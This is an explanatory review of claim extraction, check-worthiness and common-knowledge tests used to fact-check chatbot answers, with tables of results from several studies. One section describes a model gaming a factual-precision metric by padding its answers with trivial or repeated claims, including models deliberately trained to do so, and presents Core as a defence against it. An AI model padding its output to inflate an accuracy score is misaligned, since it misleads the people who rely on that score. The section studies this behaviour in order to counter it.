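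Splitting can also change what a sentence means. Metropolitansky and Larson examined an answer that included the claim that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. An extractor split this into two claims, that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. A fact-checker could confirm both without checking whether music can stimulate the release of dopamine. In another case, the claims extracted from a sentence about Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed included both that Einstein recognized this and that light always travels at a constant speed. The second claim turned Einstein's view into a general assertion.

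The Ottawa price would have the same problem if an extractor shortened it to "A hotel room in Ottawa costs $231 a night". This version omits the month and the words "on average", so a searcher could find a room at almost any price and judge the claim right or wrong accordingly.

Some claims can't be split without losing their meaning, because the meaning depends on how the parts connect. *VERISCORE* gives the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Instructions have a similar problem, since a program could confirm every step of a recipe but fail to detect that the steps are in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch this error.

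### Restoring the missing context

Replacing pronouns is the most familiar part of decontextualisation, though in a longer chat the words that explain "it" may be several turns back. Other words depend on context too. Wang and colleagues discuss the claim "Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms", which has no pronoun but makes sense only if the reader knows the previous sentence was about Canada.

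Replacing a vague phrase with the wrong meaning is worse than leaving it unchanged. One Copilot answer listed several medical advances, ending with digital health, and then said that "these technologies" could make care more affordable. The phrase referred to digital health tools such as telemedicine. An extractor applied it to the whole list, so the answer appeared to include the claim that brain mapping would make care cheaper.

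People find it hard to judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might show that he opposes healthcare regulation. A program would then label the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

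They therefore test whether context changes the verdict. A model rewrites each claim with as much context as the answer offers, and a program then searches for evidence on the short and long versions separately. If the verdicts differ, the short version lacked context that mattered. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. That is a high rate for a system that produces only verdicts, though some of the differences may come from the searches themselves, since the two versions bring up different pages.

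### Claims that stay vague

Adding context to a claim won't help if the original sentence was vague. For example, SAFE extracted the claim "All My Sons has key themes" from a text about Arthur Miller's play. Nobody could show this claim to be false, because it doesn't name a theme.

Filtering for verifiability removes only some of these claims. In the VeriScore paper, annotators checked 320 claims that had passed its filter, using up to ten search results for each. They found support for 55% of the claims and contradictions for about 3%, and could not settle the other 42%. One unsettled claim was that a named journal had published a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine in 2019. Even with the journal, subject and year, the annotators could not identify the review.

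The 42% overstates how many claims were unverifiable, because the annotators saw only short search results and a longer search might have settled more. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims into a single "unsupported" category, so a vague claim can lower an answer's score as much as a false one.

### Three extractors and their instructions

Huo and colleagues used a single short prompt. VeriScore gives the model much more detailed instructions, as does Claimify, an extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research.

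| | Short prompt | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to extract | Statements that are true or false and "worth validating" | Single events or states, with the details needed to identify them | Specific and verifiable propositions |
| What to leave out | Subjective claims | Advice, fiction and opinions | Opinions, advice, speculation, generic statements, introductions and summaries |
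| What the model reads | The question and the whole answer | One sentence, with up to three before it and one after | One sentence, with up to five before it and, in the first stage, five after |
| If a reference is unclear | No instruction | Resolve it from the context | Resolve it if readers would agree on the meaning, otherwise drop the sentence |

Only the short prompt includes the criterion that a statement be worth checking, and it doesn't define "worth checking". GPT-3.5 extracted the statement that the song "Rise Up" exists, which suggests that it did not apply this criterion strictly. The prompt also doesn't require statements to make sense on their own. Huo and colleagues partly made up for this by searching with the original question and the statement together.

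VeriScore splits a text into claims, decontextualises them and filters them in one prompt. It found about 3 verifiable claims per 100 sentences in creative stories and 231 per 100 in continuations of non-fiction books. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore because the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance check. Raters looking at two lists also probably notice an absurd claim more easily than a missing one. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run on GPT-5, as its main measure of accuracy.

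Claimify uses three prompts in sequence. In the first stage, Selection, the model decides whether a sentence has any verifiable content and removes whatever is unverifiable. For example, in a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model keeps the number and removes "mind blowing." The model makes this decision three times, and the sentence goes forward only if the model finds verifiable content at least twice.

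In the Disambiguation stage, the model looks for words or constructions with more than one meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson's example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text says that Company A makes solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, most readers would choose the second meaning, and the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If the text calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers would have no basis for choosing, and Claimify drops the sentence. The last stage, Decomposition, splits the remaining sentences into claims and adds brackets around any context the model has inferred.

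Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence even if part of it is clear. One such sentence credited Niels Bohr, Erwin Schrödinger, Wolfgang Pauli, Linus Pauling and others with developing quantum mechanics and electron shell theory in the early 20th century. The model could not determine who had developed which, so none of the sentence was checked, including the date. Claimify's instructions treat vagueness separately from ambiguity, and a claim that an executive was "involved in the early days" of a company can pass.

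### How much each extractor misses

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot on a wide range of topics. Three people labelled its 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim specific enough to verify. Agreement between the labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round. Of the sentences used for scoring, 63% contained such a claim.

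The researchers ran every extractor on the same version of GPT-4o. DnD, in the second-to-last row of the table, is another extractor that splits and decontextualises in a single prompt. An extractor gets credit for a sentence if it took at least one claim from that sentence.

| Extractor | Claims per answer | Factual sentences found | Other sentences left out | F1 | Claims that follow from the answer |
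|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 32 | 93.9% | 88.3% | 0.94 | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.80 | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 61 | 99.5% | 6.5% | 0.78 | 96.6% |
| DnD | 73 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.78 | 89.1% |
| Flagging every sentence | – | 100% | 0% | 0.77 | – |

SAFE and DnD are barely better than flagging every sentence, which fits the complaint that they extract everything. VeriScore missed about a third of the sentences with factual claims. When the researchers broke sentences into smaller pieces of information, VeriScore's claims covered 56% of the verifiable material, compared with 88% for Claimify. The number of claims extracted per answer varies almost fourfold between extractors, so any estimate of how many claims chatbots make depends on which extractor is used.

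Missing a claim is a more serious fault than extracting a useless one. A later step can still discard "3.2 is a number", another of SAFE's extractions, before anyone searches for evidence. But if an extractor misses the Ottawa hotel price, no later step will consider whether it was worth checking.

Claimify's lead is probably real but smaller than it looks. The labellers' guidelines and Claimify's first prompt share many worked examples, such as rewriting a sentence about a partnership that "illustrates the power of innovation" to say only that the partnership exists. The other extractors were scored against the same standard without being given it. One labeller was also an author, and that person's label decided most disagreements. The scores leave out sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, but this matters little because ambiguous and malformed sentences together made up only 9%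 of the total, and malformed sentences alone made up 8%.

### Four classes and three levels of importance

The extractors above separate verifiable claims from everything else. *Factcheck-Bench* goes further and sorts statements by kind and by importance. Its four classes are factual claim, opinion, not a claim (such as a question or an exclamation) and other (such as a chatbot's remark that as a language model it cannot do something). Annotators also rated how important each statement was to the answer. The Ottawa reply might come out like this:

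| Sentence | Class | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| What a great idea for a trip! | Not a claim | Less important |
| Ottawa is more charming than Toronto. | Opinion | Intermediate |
| I compared several booking sites before answering. | Other | Less important |
| Canada is a country. | Factual claim | Less important |
| In July 2025, a hotel room in Ottawa cost $231 a night on average. | Factual claim | Most important |

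Wang and colleagues needed a new definition of check-worthiness because ClaimBuster's depends on what the general public wants to know. They assume that chatbot users want to know whether every factual claim in an answer is true. This assumption suits a private conversation better, but it goes too far, because a person asking about Ottawa hotels already knows that Canada is a country and doesn't want it confirmed.

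The written guidelines make an exception for facts as obvious as the sun rising in the east, but it seems to have had no effect. The annotators marked 661 of the 678 claims in the final data as check-worthy, including every factual claim. The other 17 were 16 opinions and one non-claim.

The choice of answers may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues wanted answers that were full of facts and likely to be wrong, so they collected known ChatGPT failures and added answers that scored badly on an automatic accuracy test. Of the 94 answers they kept, 61 contained errors. Obvious facts may be rarer in such answers than in ordinary conversations.

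The importance ratings are also lopsided, with 419 claims (62%) in the top level, 227 (33%) in the middle and 32 (5%) at the bottom. Wang and colleagues conclude that users care about almost the whole answer. However, the ratings came from ten students and academics familiar with fact-checking, and an ordinary user might have been less interested. The test of automatic check-worthiness detection used only the class labels, not these ratings.

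For that test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 instructions without any examples and compared it with a program that always answers "check-worthy". The results are now of historical interest:

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a factual claim? | Always yes | 0.891 | 0.471 |
| Does the sentence contain a factual claim? | GPT-3.5 | 0.814 | 0.660 |
| Which class does the claim belong to? | Always "factual claim" | 0.975 | 0.329 |
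| Which class does the claim belong to? | GPT-3.5 | 0.932 | 0.319 |

The model had a higher macro-F1 on sentences, but its scores imply that it wrongly set aside 46 of the 277 sentences with a factual claim, while correctly setting aside 22 of the 34 without one. Answering yes for every sentence would have been better for a fact-checker who doesn't want to miss any claims.

The scores for sorting individual claims into factual claims, opinions and non-claims mean very little, because nearly all the claims are factual and one of the other two classes contains only one claim. Always answering "factual claim" gives an F1 of 0.987 for that class and 0 for the other two, for an average of 0.329.

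Metropolitansky and Larson later used GPT-4o to run the same project's sentence classifier on the Copilot answers. It found 96.1% of the sentences with factual claims, but its main weakness by then was that it also accepted 43.5% of the sentences without one.

### Claims that inherit a citation

AI systems that write long research reports usually cite sources, so claims can also be sorted by their citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for such systems, sorts claims by whether they need outside evidence and where in the report that evidence is cited.

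| Type | Needs outside evidence? | Where the source is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | In the same sentence | Multi-junction solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45%, with a citation |
| B | Yes | Elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | The improvement is due to the layered structure |
| C | Yes | In an earlier section or paragraph | The higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need |
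| D | No | – | A concluding sentence that sums up what the report has covered |
| E | No | – | Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy |
| F | Yes | Nowhere | The panels can last for 50 years without degrading |

Types B and C exist because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had a citation of their own. A model traces each remaining claim back to the earlier sentence it depends on and uses that sentence's citation. Han and colleagues estimate that this makes about 91% of these claims checkable.

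The borrowed citation may be the wrong one. On 131 claims of types B and C, the model had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.74. Collecting every citation within a window of 15 sentences raised recall to 0.93 but cut precision to 0.56, because the window took in many irrelevant sources. A wrong citation can make a true claim look unsupported. It is unlikely to make a false claim look true, because the program still has to find support for the claim in the source.

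Experts labelled 728 claims from two reports to test the sorting. GPT-5-mini, in the setup that Han and colleagues chose for regular use, found 91% of the experts' claims. Its F1 was 0.68 for assigning the six types and 0.79 for separating types A to C from the rest. The larger GPT-5.2 found between 93% and 96% of the claims but was worse at assigning the six types, with an F1 of about 0.6. Two reports are a small sample, and both may cite sources in unusual ways.

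The weak point of the scheme is type F, the claims that need evidence and have none. A reader has more reason to worry about these than about claims with a citation, but Han and colleagues group them with types D and E as "non-verifiable" and don't check them. An unsupported claim can lower a report's score for how much of it rests on sources, but it doesn't affect the score for factual accuracy, even if it is false.

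The Ottawa reply cites no sources, so the hotel price would be type F and "Canada is a country" would be type E. The program would check neither. For a chatbot that gives no sources, the useful distinction is between types E and F. The two-way F1 of 0.79 doesn't measure that distinction, because both types are in the same class.

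## How common knowledge and trivial claims are set aside

A program that looks up the Ottawa hotel price but skips "Canada is a country" needs a way to tell what people already know. Common knowledge means facts that nearly everyone in the intended audience knows. Nobody has a complete list of these facts, so chatbot developers, fact-checking researchers and Wikipedia's editors each use a working test. Some researchers reject such tests and want a source for every claim, however obvious.

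### Three tests for what people already know

Google's 2022 chatbot LaMDA could consult a search tool, a calculator and a translator before it replied. For its training, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) asked crowdworkers whether the chatbot's statements made claims about the external world, and whether the workers knew those claims to be true. If three different workers all knew a claim to be true, the researchers assumed that it was common knowledge and that LaMDA could make it without consulting a source.

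Crowdworkers also produced examples for LaMDA to learn from. They read its replies one at a time and answered up to three questions about each:

1. Does the reply contain a claim that might need an outside source?
2. Is the claim about anything other than the persona that LaMDA has made up?
3. Does the claim go beyond simple common sense?

If any answer was no, the worker marked the reply as good and moved on. Otherwise the worker researched the claim with the same tools as LaMDA and could then rewrite the reply. The finished chatbot learned when to search only from these examples and has no explicit rule about common knowledge.

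In one conversation, LaMDA wrote in its first draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. The dates don't fit, though the claim sounds plausible. Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, and Thoppilan and colleagues say Miró's active years ended in the late 1960s. LaMDA searched for the two names together, found nothing to support the claim, and wrote instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

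One of LaMDA's scores also excludes well-known facts. Thoppilan and colleagues measured what share of replies with claims about the world could be traced to a known source (73.2%) and what share cited one when they needed to (65%). Only the second measure leaves out facts such as "horses have four legs", so LaMDA doesn't have to cite a source for them, though one must still exist.

Three workers are a small sample. If a share k of all workers know a fact and the three answer independently, the chance that all three know it is k³. A fact that 90% of workers know would pass 73% of the time, and one that only 80% know would still pass 51% of the time.

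The second test comes from the written guidelines of *AVeriTeC*. In the project's last stage, labellers gave a verdict on each claim using only the evidence others had collected and basic facts that an average English speaker is likely to know. They could assume that Earth is a planet, that raindrops consist of water and that Canada is a country, but not that Canada is the third-largest country by land mass. Reference works usually rank Canada second by total area, so a labeller relying on memory could get this wrong. When in doubt, labellers were to treat a fact as not common knowledge.

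The guidelines also required labellers to write down any common knowledge they used that wasn't in the evidence. Someone else could then notice a bad assumption. LaMDA's test leaves no such record for readers of the chatbot's reply.

*AVeriTeC* asks labellers to guess what other people know, which is harder than reporting what they know themselves. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, people answered questions about concepts such as animals and politicians and estimated how many others would give the same answer. They tended to guess about two-thirds, whether the true share was close to 0% or close to 80%. The questions were not about common knowledge, but a labeller who overestimates agreement this much will also overestimate what everyone knows. The instruction to leave out doubtful cases corrects for some of this, but only when the labeller feels some doubt.

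Wikipedia's editors use a third test, which concerns disagreement. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a reliable source must be able to back up everything in an article, but editors only have to cite one for quotations, anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious statements about people who are living or recently died.

| | LaMDA | AVeriTeC | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
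| Test | Do three crowdworkers all know that it is true? | Is an average English speaker likely to know it? | Is anyone likely to challenge it? |
| A claim that passes as obvious | Horses have four legs | Canada is a country | The sky is blue |
| What the writer or labeller may then do | State it without consulting a source | Assume it when giving a verdict | Leave out the citation |

The example in the last column comes from "You don't need to cite that the sky is blue", an essay that 91 Wikipedia editors have worked on since 2007. The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, republished it as *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022). The essay complains that many editors misunderstand the citation policy.

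Applying the policy takes judgement. *Citation Needed* (2019) found no single definitive list of reasons why a statement on Wikipedia should or shouldn't have a citation. To develop one, it removed the citations from sentences in Featured Articles and asked 36 editors of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias which sentences needed a source and why.

Wikipedia can base its test on what readers will challenge because it has many readers, and any of them can object. A private chat usually has only one reader, and if that person knows little about hotel prices, no one will challenge the $231. A program that waited for a challenge would never look it up. Applying Wikipedia's test to a chatbot's answer therefore requires imagining what a well-informed reader would object to.

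### The case for exempting nothing

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) take the opposite view in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They audited four search tools that answer questions in prose with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They held that every statement about the external world should have a citation, even if it seems trivially true.

They made exceptions for statements about the system itself, such as "As a language model, I do not have the ability to ban books," and for questions to the user, such as "Would you like to learn more?"

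Liu and colleagues include obvious statements because the system may have got them wrong and because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Their example is "The Pope is Catholic", which English speakers use as a standard example of something obvious but which a reader from a country with few Christians might not know. If the system gives a source for every statement, readers can check the ones they doubt, so the system doesn't need to guess what each reader knows.

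They took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, but their standard is stricter because it doesn't exempt claims that nobody is likely to challenge.

Liu and colleagues' rule requires citations even for common knowledge, which can lower a tool's score. Suppose an answer has ten factual sentences, two of which are common knowledge and have no citation. If citations fully support six of the other eight, the answer scores 60% under this rule and 75% under a rule that exempts common knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the tools' sentences. That figure is not comparable with LaMDA's 65%, which leaves out well-known facts and counts whether a reply cites its sources at all.

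An exemption for common knowledge should cover only claims that people know to be true, so the argument that chatbots make mistakes counts against it only for falsehoods that people think they know. If LaMDA had written that horses have five legs, for example, three crowdworkers would not have known it to be true, and the claim would not have been exempt. The argument that readers differ is stronger, because no test based on a group of labellers can guarantee that a particular reader knows what the group knows.

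The work of checking every claim counts against both arguments. A search tool that has already retrieved web pages to write its answer can cite a source for one more sentence with little extra work, but a chatbot that answers from memory would have to run a new search. If six of the 23 claims in VeriScore's average answer were common knowledge, exempting them would save about a quarter of the searches. That saving is useful but modest, and a service that wrongly exempts some claims to get it may end up worse off.

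Liu and colleagues' rule therefore suits an audit, where people read every sentence anyway and a consistent standard matters more than the extra work. It is less suitable for a live chatbot, because few readers would want to wait for a search to confirm a claim such as "Canada is a country".

### How padding inflates an accuracy score

Obvious claims also make a chatbot's accuracy harder to measure. A model can raise its factual precision, the share of its claims that evidence supports, by adding claims that could hardly be false. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

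Core, the program they developed to prevent this, works between claim extraction and checking. It takes the list of claims from an extractor such as FActScore's and keeps only those that are informative and don't repeat one another. For each claim i, it sets xᵢ to 1 to keep the claim or 0 to drop it, and chooses the combination with the greatest total weight:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse

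and Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

The first condition prevents repetition. If one claim implies another, Core can keep only one of the two.

The second condition limits the share of kept claims that the extractor has made up. At least a chosen share p of the kept claims must follow from the sentences they were extracted from. A claim that follows from its sentence has pᵢ = p − 1, and any other claim has pᵢ = p. The sum of pᵢ over the kept claims is at or below zero only if this minimum share is met.

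The weight w measures how informative a claim is. Jiang and colleagues start with a set H of "bleached" claims, which are likely to be true of almost anything in the subject area. For biographies, they include "X is a person", "X breathes", "X exists" and "X is famous". A language model then estimates how probable the claim c would be if one knew only a bleached claim h:

w(c) = min over h in H of −log P(c | h)

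A claim that is almost certain given one of the bleached claims has a weight close to zero. Core subtracts a small amount, ε, from the weight, which makes it negative. Core then drops the claim because including it would lower the total.

Suppose a chatbot gives the two hotel prices from the Ottawa reply, and evidence supports the July price but contradicts the November price. The answer's factual precision is 50%. Suppose the chatbot then pads the answer with two paraphrases of the July price and four trivial statements. The bleached claims are "Ottawa exists" and "Ottawa is a place". The example uses invented probabilities, the natural logarithm and an ε of 0.02.

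| Claim | Supported? | Highest probability given a bleached claim | Weight before subtracting ε | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A room cost $231 a night on average in July 2025 | Yes | 0.01 | 4.61 | Yes |
| A room cost $164 a night on average in November 2025 | No | 0.01 | 4.61 | Yes |
| Two paraphrases of the July price | Yes | 0.01 each | 4.61 each | No, repetition |
| Ottawa exists | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | No, trivial |
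| Ottawa is a place | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | No, trivial |
| Ottawa has a name | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | No, trivial |
| People have heard of Ottawa | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | No, trivial |

The padding raises factual precision to 7/8, or 88%, but adds no information about hotel prices. Core removes six of the eight claims, which returns the score to 50%.

The weights also help when an extractor splits a sentence into overlapping claims. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples is the claim that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. An extractor might also list the claims that he was the Command Module Pilot and that he was a pilot. Because these overlap, Core can keep only one, and it keeps the full version because that is the least predictable. Similarly, a model guessing at a coin toss could claim both heads and tails and get credit for the correct half. Core keeps the combined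 claim that the coin lands both ways, which is false, so the score is zero.

To test the program, the researchers trained two language models, Mistral, which is small, and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repetitive statements. They compared these with ordinary biographies from Mistral.

| Biographies | FActScore alone | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
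| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 could score 28 percentage points higher than ordinary Mistral just by stating the obvious. GPT-2 gained less from repetition, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat that fact.

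Jiang and colleagues also rewrote about half of the supported claims in some biographies to make them false, then added padding. Fewer than ten padding sentences were enough for the corrupted biographies to score higher than the originals under FActScore, but they never did so with Core.

Core also changes the scores of ordinary answers. In five of the six comparisons, the score for Mistral's ordinary text fell by less than 6 percentage points, but for medical questions it fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Either those answers contained more padding or Core removed supported claims that it should have kept, and it's unclear from the scores alone which happened. Core uses other models to judge whether one claim implies another, and those models make mistakes.

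A claim can be common knowledge without being trivial in Core's sense. Nearly everyone knows that Joe Biden was president of the United States, but this doesn't follow from his being a person who exists and breathes, so Core would keep it. It would also keep "Canada is a country" unless someone added that sentence to the bleached claims. Users can write their own bleached claims, but to decide which ones to include they would need a test for common knowledge, such as those used for LaMDA and *AVeriTeC*.

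Core's rule against repetition is useful even without the weights. Whether a claim is worth checking can depend on which other claims a program will already check. If an answer states the July hotel price three times in different words, the program needs to search for it only once.

### False beliefs that pass as common knowledge

Many people believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. If a chatbot repeated this and all three crowdworkers believed it, LaMDA's test would exempt it from checking. The k³ formula applies to false beliefs too, so a falsehood that 80% of workers believe would go unchecked about half the time.

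Asking workers how sure they are would not help much. Research described in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* found that when people choose between two answers, their confidence depends on how many others would choose the same answer, not on whether it is correct. A labeller who believes a popular mistake therefore feels sure of it. *AVeriTeC*'s instruction about doubtful cases fails here too, because it relies on the labeller feeling some doubt.

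Wikipedia's test catches popular misconceptions better than LaMDA's. On Wikipedia, a claim loses its exemption once a single editor challenges it, and at least one of the thousands of editors is likely to have read about the brain myth. One person can also end the exemption under LaMDA's test, since all three workers must know the claim to be true, but a group of three is much less likely to include someone who knows better. A larger panel with the same rule would catch more misconceptions but exempt fewer real facts. With ten workers, a fact that 90% of people know would be exempted only 35% of the time.

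### How widely people share common sense

All of these tests assume a body of facts that nearly everyone knows. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured how far people agree on what seems self-evident. They recruited 2,046 people online and gave each 50 claims from a collection of 4,407. Participants said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

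The researchers calculated two quantities for each claim. Consensus, c, measures how far opinion is from an even split, where p is the share of people who agree:

c = 2 × |p − 1/2|

Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority's view. The claim's "commonsensicality", m, combines the two:

m = √(c × a)

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, use the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country" as an example. Of 22 people, 19 agreed with it, so consensus is 2 × (19/22 − 1/2), or 73%. Twenty-one expected most others to agree, so awareness is 95%. The claim's commonsensicality is 83%.

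Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Nguyen and colleagues report that statements of fact, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions. This supports exempting simple facts from checking, but not general observations about people or society, even though these can feel just as obvious to the person who makes them.

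Few people share a large set of beliefs. According to Ruomeng Liu's 2024 slides on Whiting and Watts's paper, the researchers took 50 claims with varying levels of agreement, used a statistical model to predict the answers participants had not given, and then looked for groups who gave the same answers. The largest group that agreed on a quarter of the claims contained about 8% of the people, and almost no one agreed on half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

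That may be true of whole sets of beliefs, but it is weaker evidence about single facts. If 80% of people agree with each of 12 claims, independently of one another, only about 7% agree with all 12. A group of 8% is therefore compatible with fairly high agreement on each claim. The collection also included political campaign emails and aphorisms, and participants rated nearly two-thirds of its statements as opinions. "Canada is a country" could be common knowledge even if people disagree about most of the other statements.

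The same arithmetic is less reassuring for a chatbot's answer. If an answer contains 12 exempt facts, each known to 95% of readers, and knowing one fact is independent of knowing another, only 54% of readers know all 12. The other 46% would meet at least one unfamiliar fact that the program had treated as too obvious to check, which is the situation Liu and colleagues worry about.

Agreement scores also vary with who happens to take part. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves, the correlation between the two halves' scores for the statements was only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Each statement had about 23 ratings, or roughly a dozen per half. LaMDA's panels had only three people, so chance will have affected the result more.

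A developer might replace the panel with a language model. Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 of them, many now outdated, by treating the probability that a model answered "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agreed. The best model's scores correlated with the human participants' scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. Several models gave most statements a score close to 0% or 100%, so a program that relied on one of them would have trouble identifying facts that most people know but many don't.

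### Obvious to whom?

Whiting and Watts found that age, income and political views made little difference to how closely a person's judgements matched those of others. However, all but 10 of the people they recruited were from the United States, according to the appendix to the 2025 preprint by Nguyen and colleagues. The data therefore can't show how much common sense people in different countries share.

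For *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) surveyed people in Ghana and the United States to create 525 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, then put the questions to several language models. Every model favoured the answers that Americans preferred. When a question specified the country, the models adapted to some extent but still did better on the American context. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024), which tested models on the everyday knowledge of five cultures, also found large performance gaps between the cultures.

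A program that used one of these models to recognise common knowledge would make two kinds of mistake for a reader in Ghana. It would waste searches on things the reader has known since childhood. It would also make the worse mistake of skipping things that are obvious only to Americans, and the reader would have no way of knowing that nobody had checked them. An American asking about customs in Ghana would have a similar problem if the program treated what Ghanaians know as common knowledge.

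Professional knowledge creates the same difficulty within one country. Pharmacists know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so the claim is common knowledge in a reply to a pharmacist. A parent with a bottle of each may not know it, and could give a child a double dose if a chatbot got it wrong. LaMDA's test would probably not exempt the claim, since three randomly chosen crowdworkers are unlikely to all know it, but a panel of pharmacists would exempt it. Specialist labellers can therefore be a poor choice for deciding what the public already knows, even though they are better at judging whether a medical claim is true.

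## How language models are prompted to judge check-worthiness

Developers can use a language model to apply a definition of check-worthiness in two ways. One is to fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on sentences that people have labelled, often thousands of them. The other is to write the definition into a prompt and have a large language model label each claim. A prompted classifier needs no training examples, and a developer can change its criteria by editing a few sentences instead of paying people to label everything again.

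### From guidelines to prompt

The obvious text to put in the prompt is the guidelines written for human labellers. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tested how well this works on five English datasets whose rules differ widely:

| Dataset | Material | What the labellers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | US presidential debates | Claims whose truth would interest the general public |
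| CheckThat! 2022 | Tweets about Covid-19 | Claims that a professional fact-checker should verify |
| Environmental Claims | Environmental articles and reports | Suggestions that a product or service is good for the environment |
| NewsClaims | News articles about Covid-19 | Claims on any of four Covid-19 topics |
| PoliClaim | Speeches by US governors | Verifiable claims, whether or not they matter |

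For each dataset they wrote prompts at four levels of detail, keeping the original wording of the guidelines where they could:

- V0 is a bare question, such as "Does the following sentence contain a check-worthy claim?"
- V1 describes the task and lists the possible labels. For ClaimBuster, it names the three labels without explaining them.
- V2 also explains the labels or sets out general principles.
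- V3 also includes examples from the guidelines.

Majer and Šnajder gave the prompts to OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo and to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. These are 2024 models, far behind current ones, so their scores matter less now than how the scores changed with the prompt. The table shows F1 for gpt-4-turbo. BERT is a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned for comparison. The last column is calculated from the share of positive labels in each dataset.

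| Dataset | V0 | V1 | V2 | V3 | Fine-tuned BERT | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | 0.805 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.938 | Under 0.5 |
| Covid-19 tweets | 0.467 | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.472 | 0.415 |
| Environmental claims | 0.416 | 0.773 | 0.690 | 0.596 | 0.822 | 0.404 |
| Covid-19 news | 0.583 | 0.572 | 0.480 | 0.523 | 0.771 (different test set) | 0.667 |
| Governors' speeches | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.541 | 0.563 | 0.881 | 0.779 |

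### Why more detail can hurt

More detailed prompts steadily improved scores only on the debates. On environmental claims, asking only whether a claim was check-worthy did about as well as flagging everything, because the word "check-worthy" does not refer to green advertising. The V1 prompt included the European Commission's definition of an environmental claim, and all three models' scores rose sharply. Llama's rose from 0.290 to 0.755.

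V2 added several reasons to reject a sentence, such as being too technical for an ordinary consumer or not specific enough about the environmental benefit. The score of gpt-4-turbo fell, and it fell again when V3 added examples. The model probably applied the reasons for rejection more strictly than the labellers had. The governors' speeches provide better evidence of this. All three models misjudged 65 of those sentences at every level from V1 to V3, each time rejecting a sentence the labellers had accepted.

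Some guidelines also translate badly into a yes-or-no prompt. Labellers of the Covid-19 tweets chose among four answers: no need to check, too trivial to check, worth checking but not urgent, and very urgent. The "too trivial" answer covers claims that a non-expert could look up, such as one that US GDP grew by 50% last year. Majer and Šnajder merged the four answers into two, so the "no" label had to cover jokes, dull claims and wild falsehoods. The news guidelines never mention check-worthiness. At all four levels, gpt-4-turbo did worse on the news articles than flagging everything would have.

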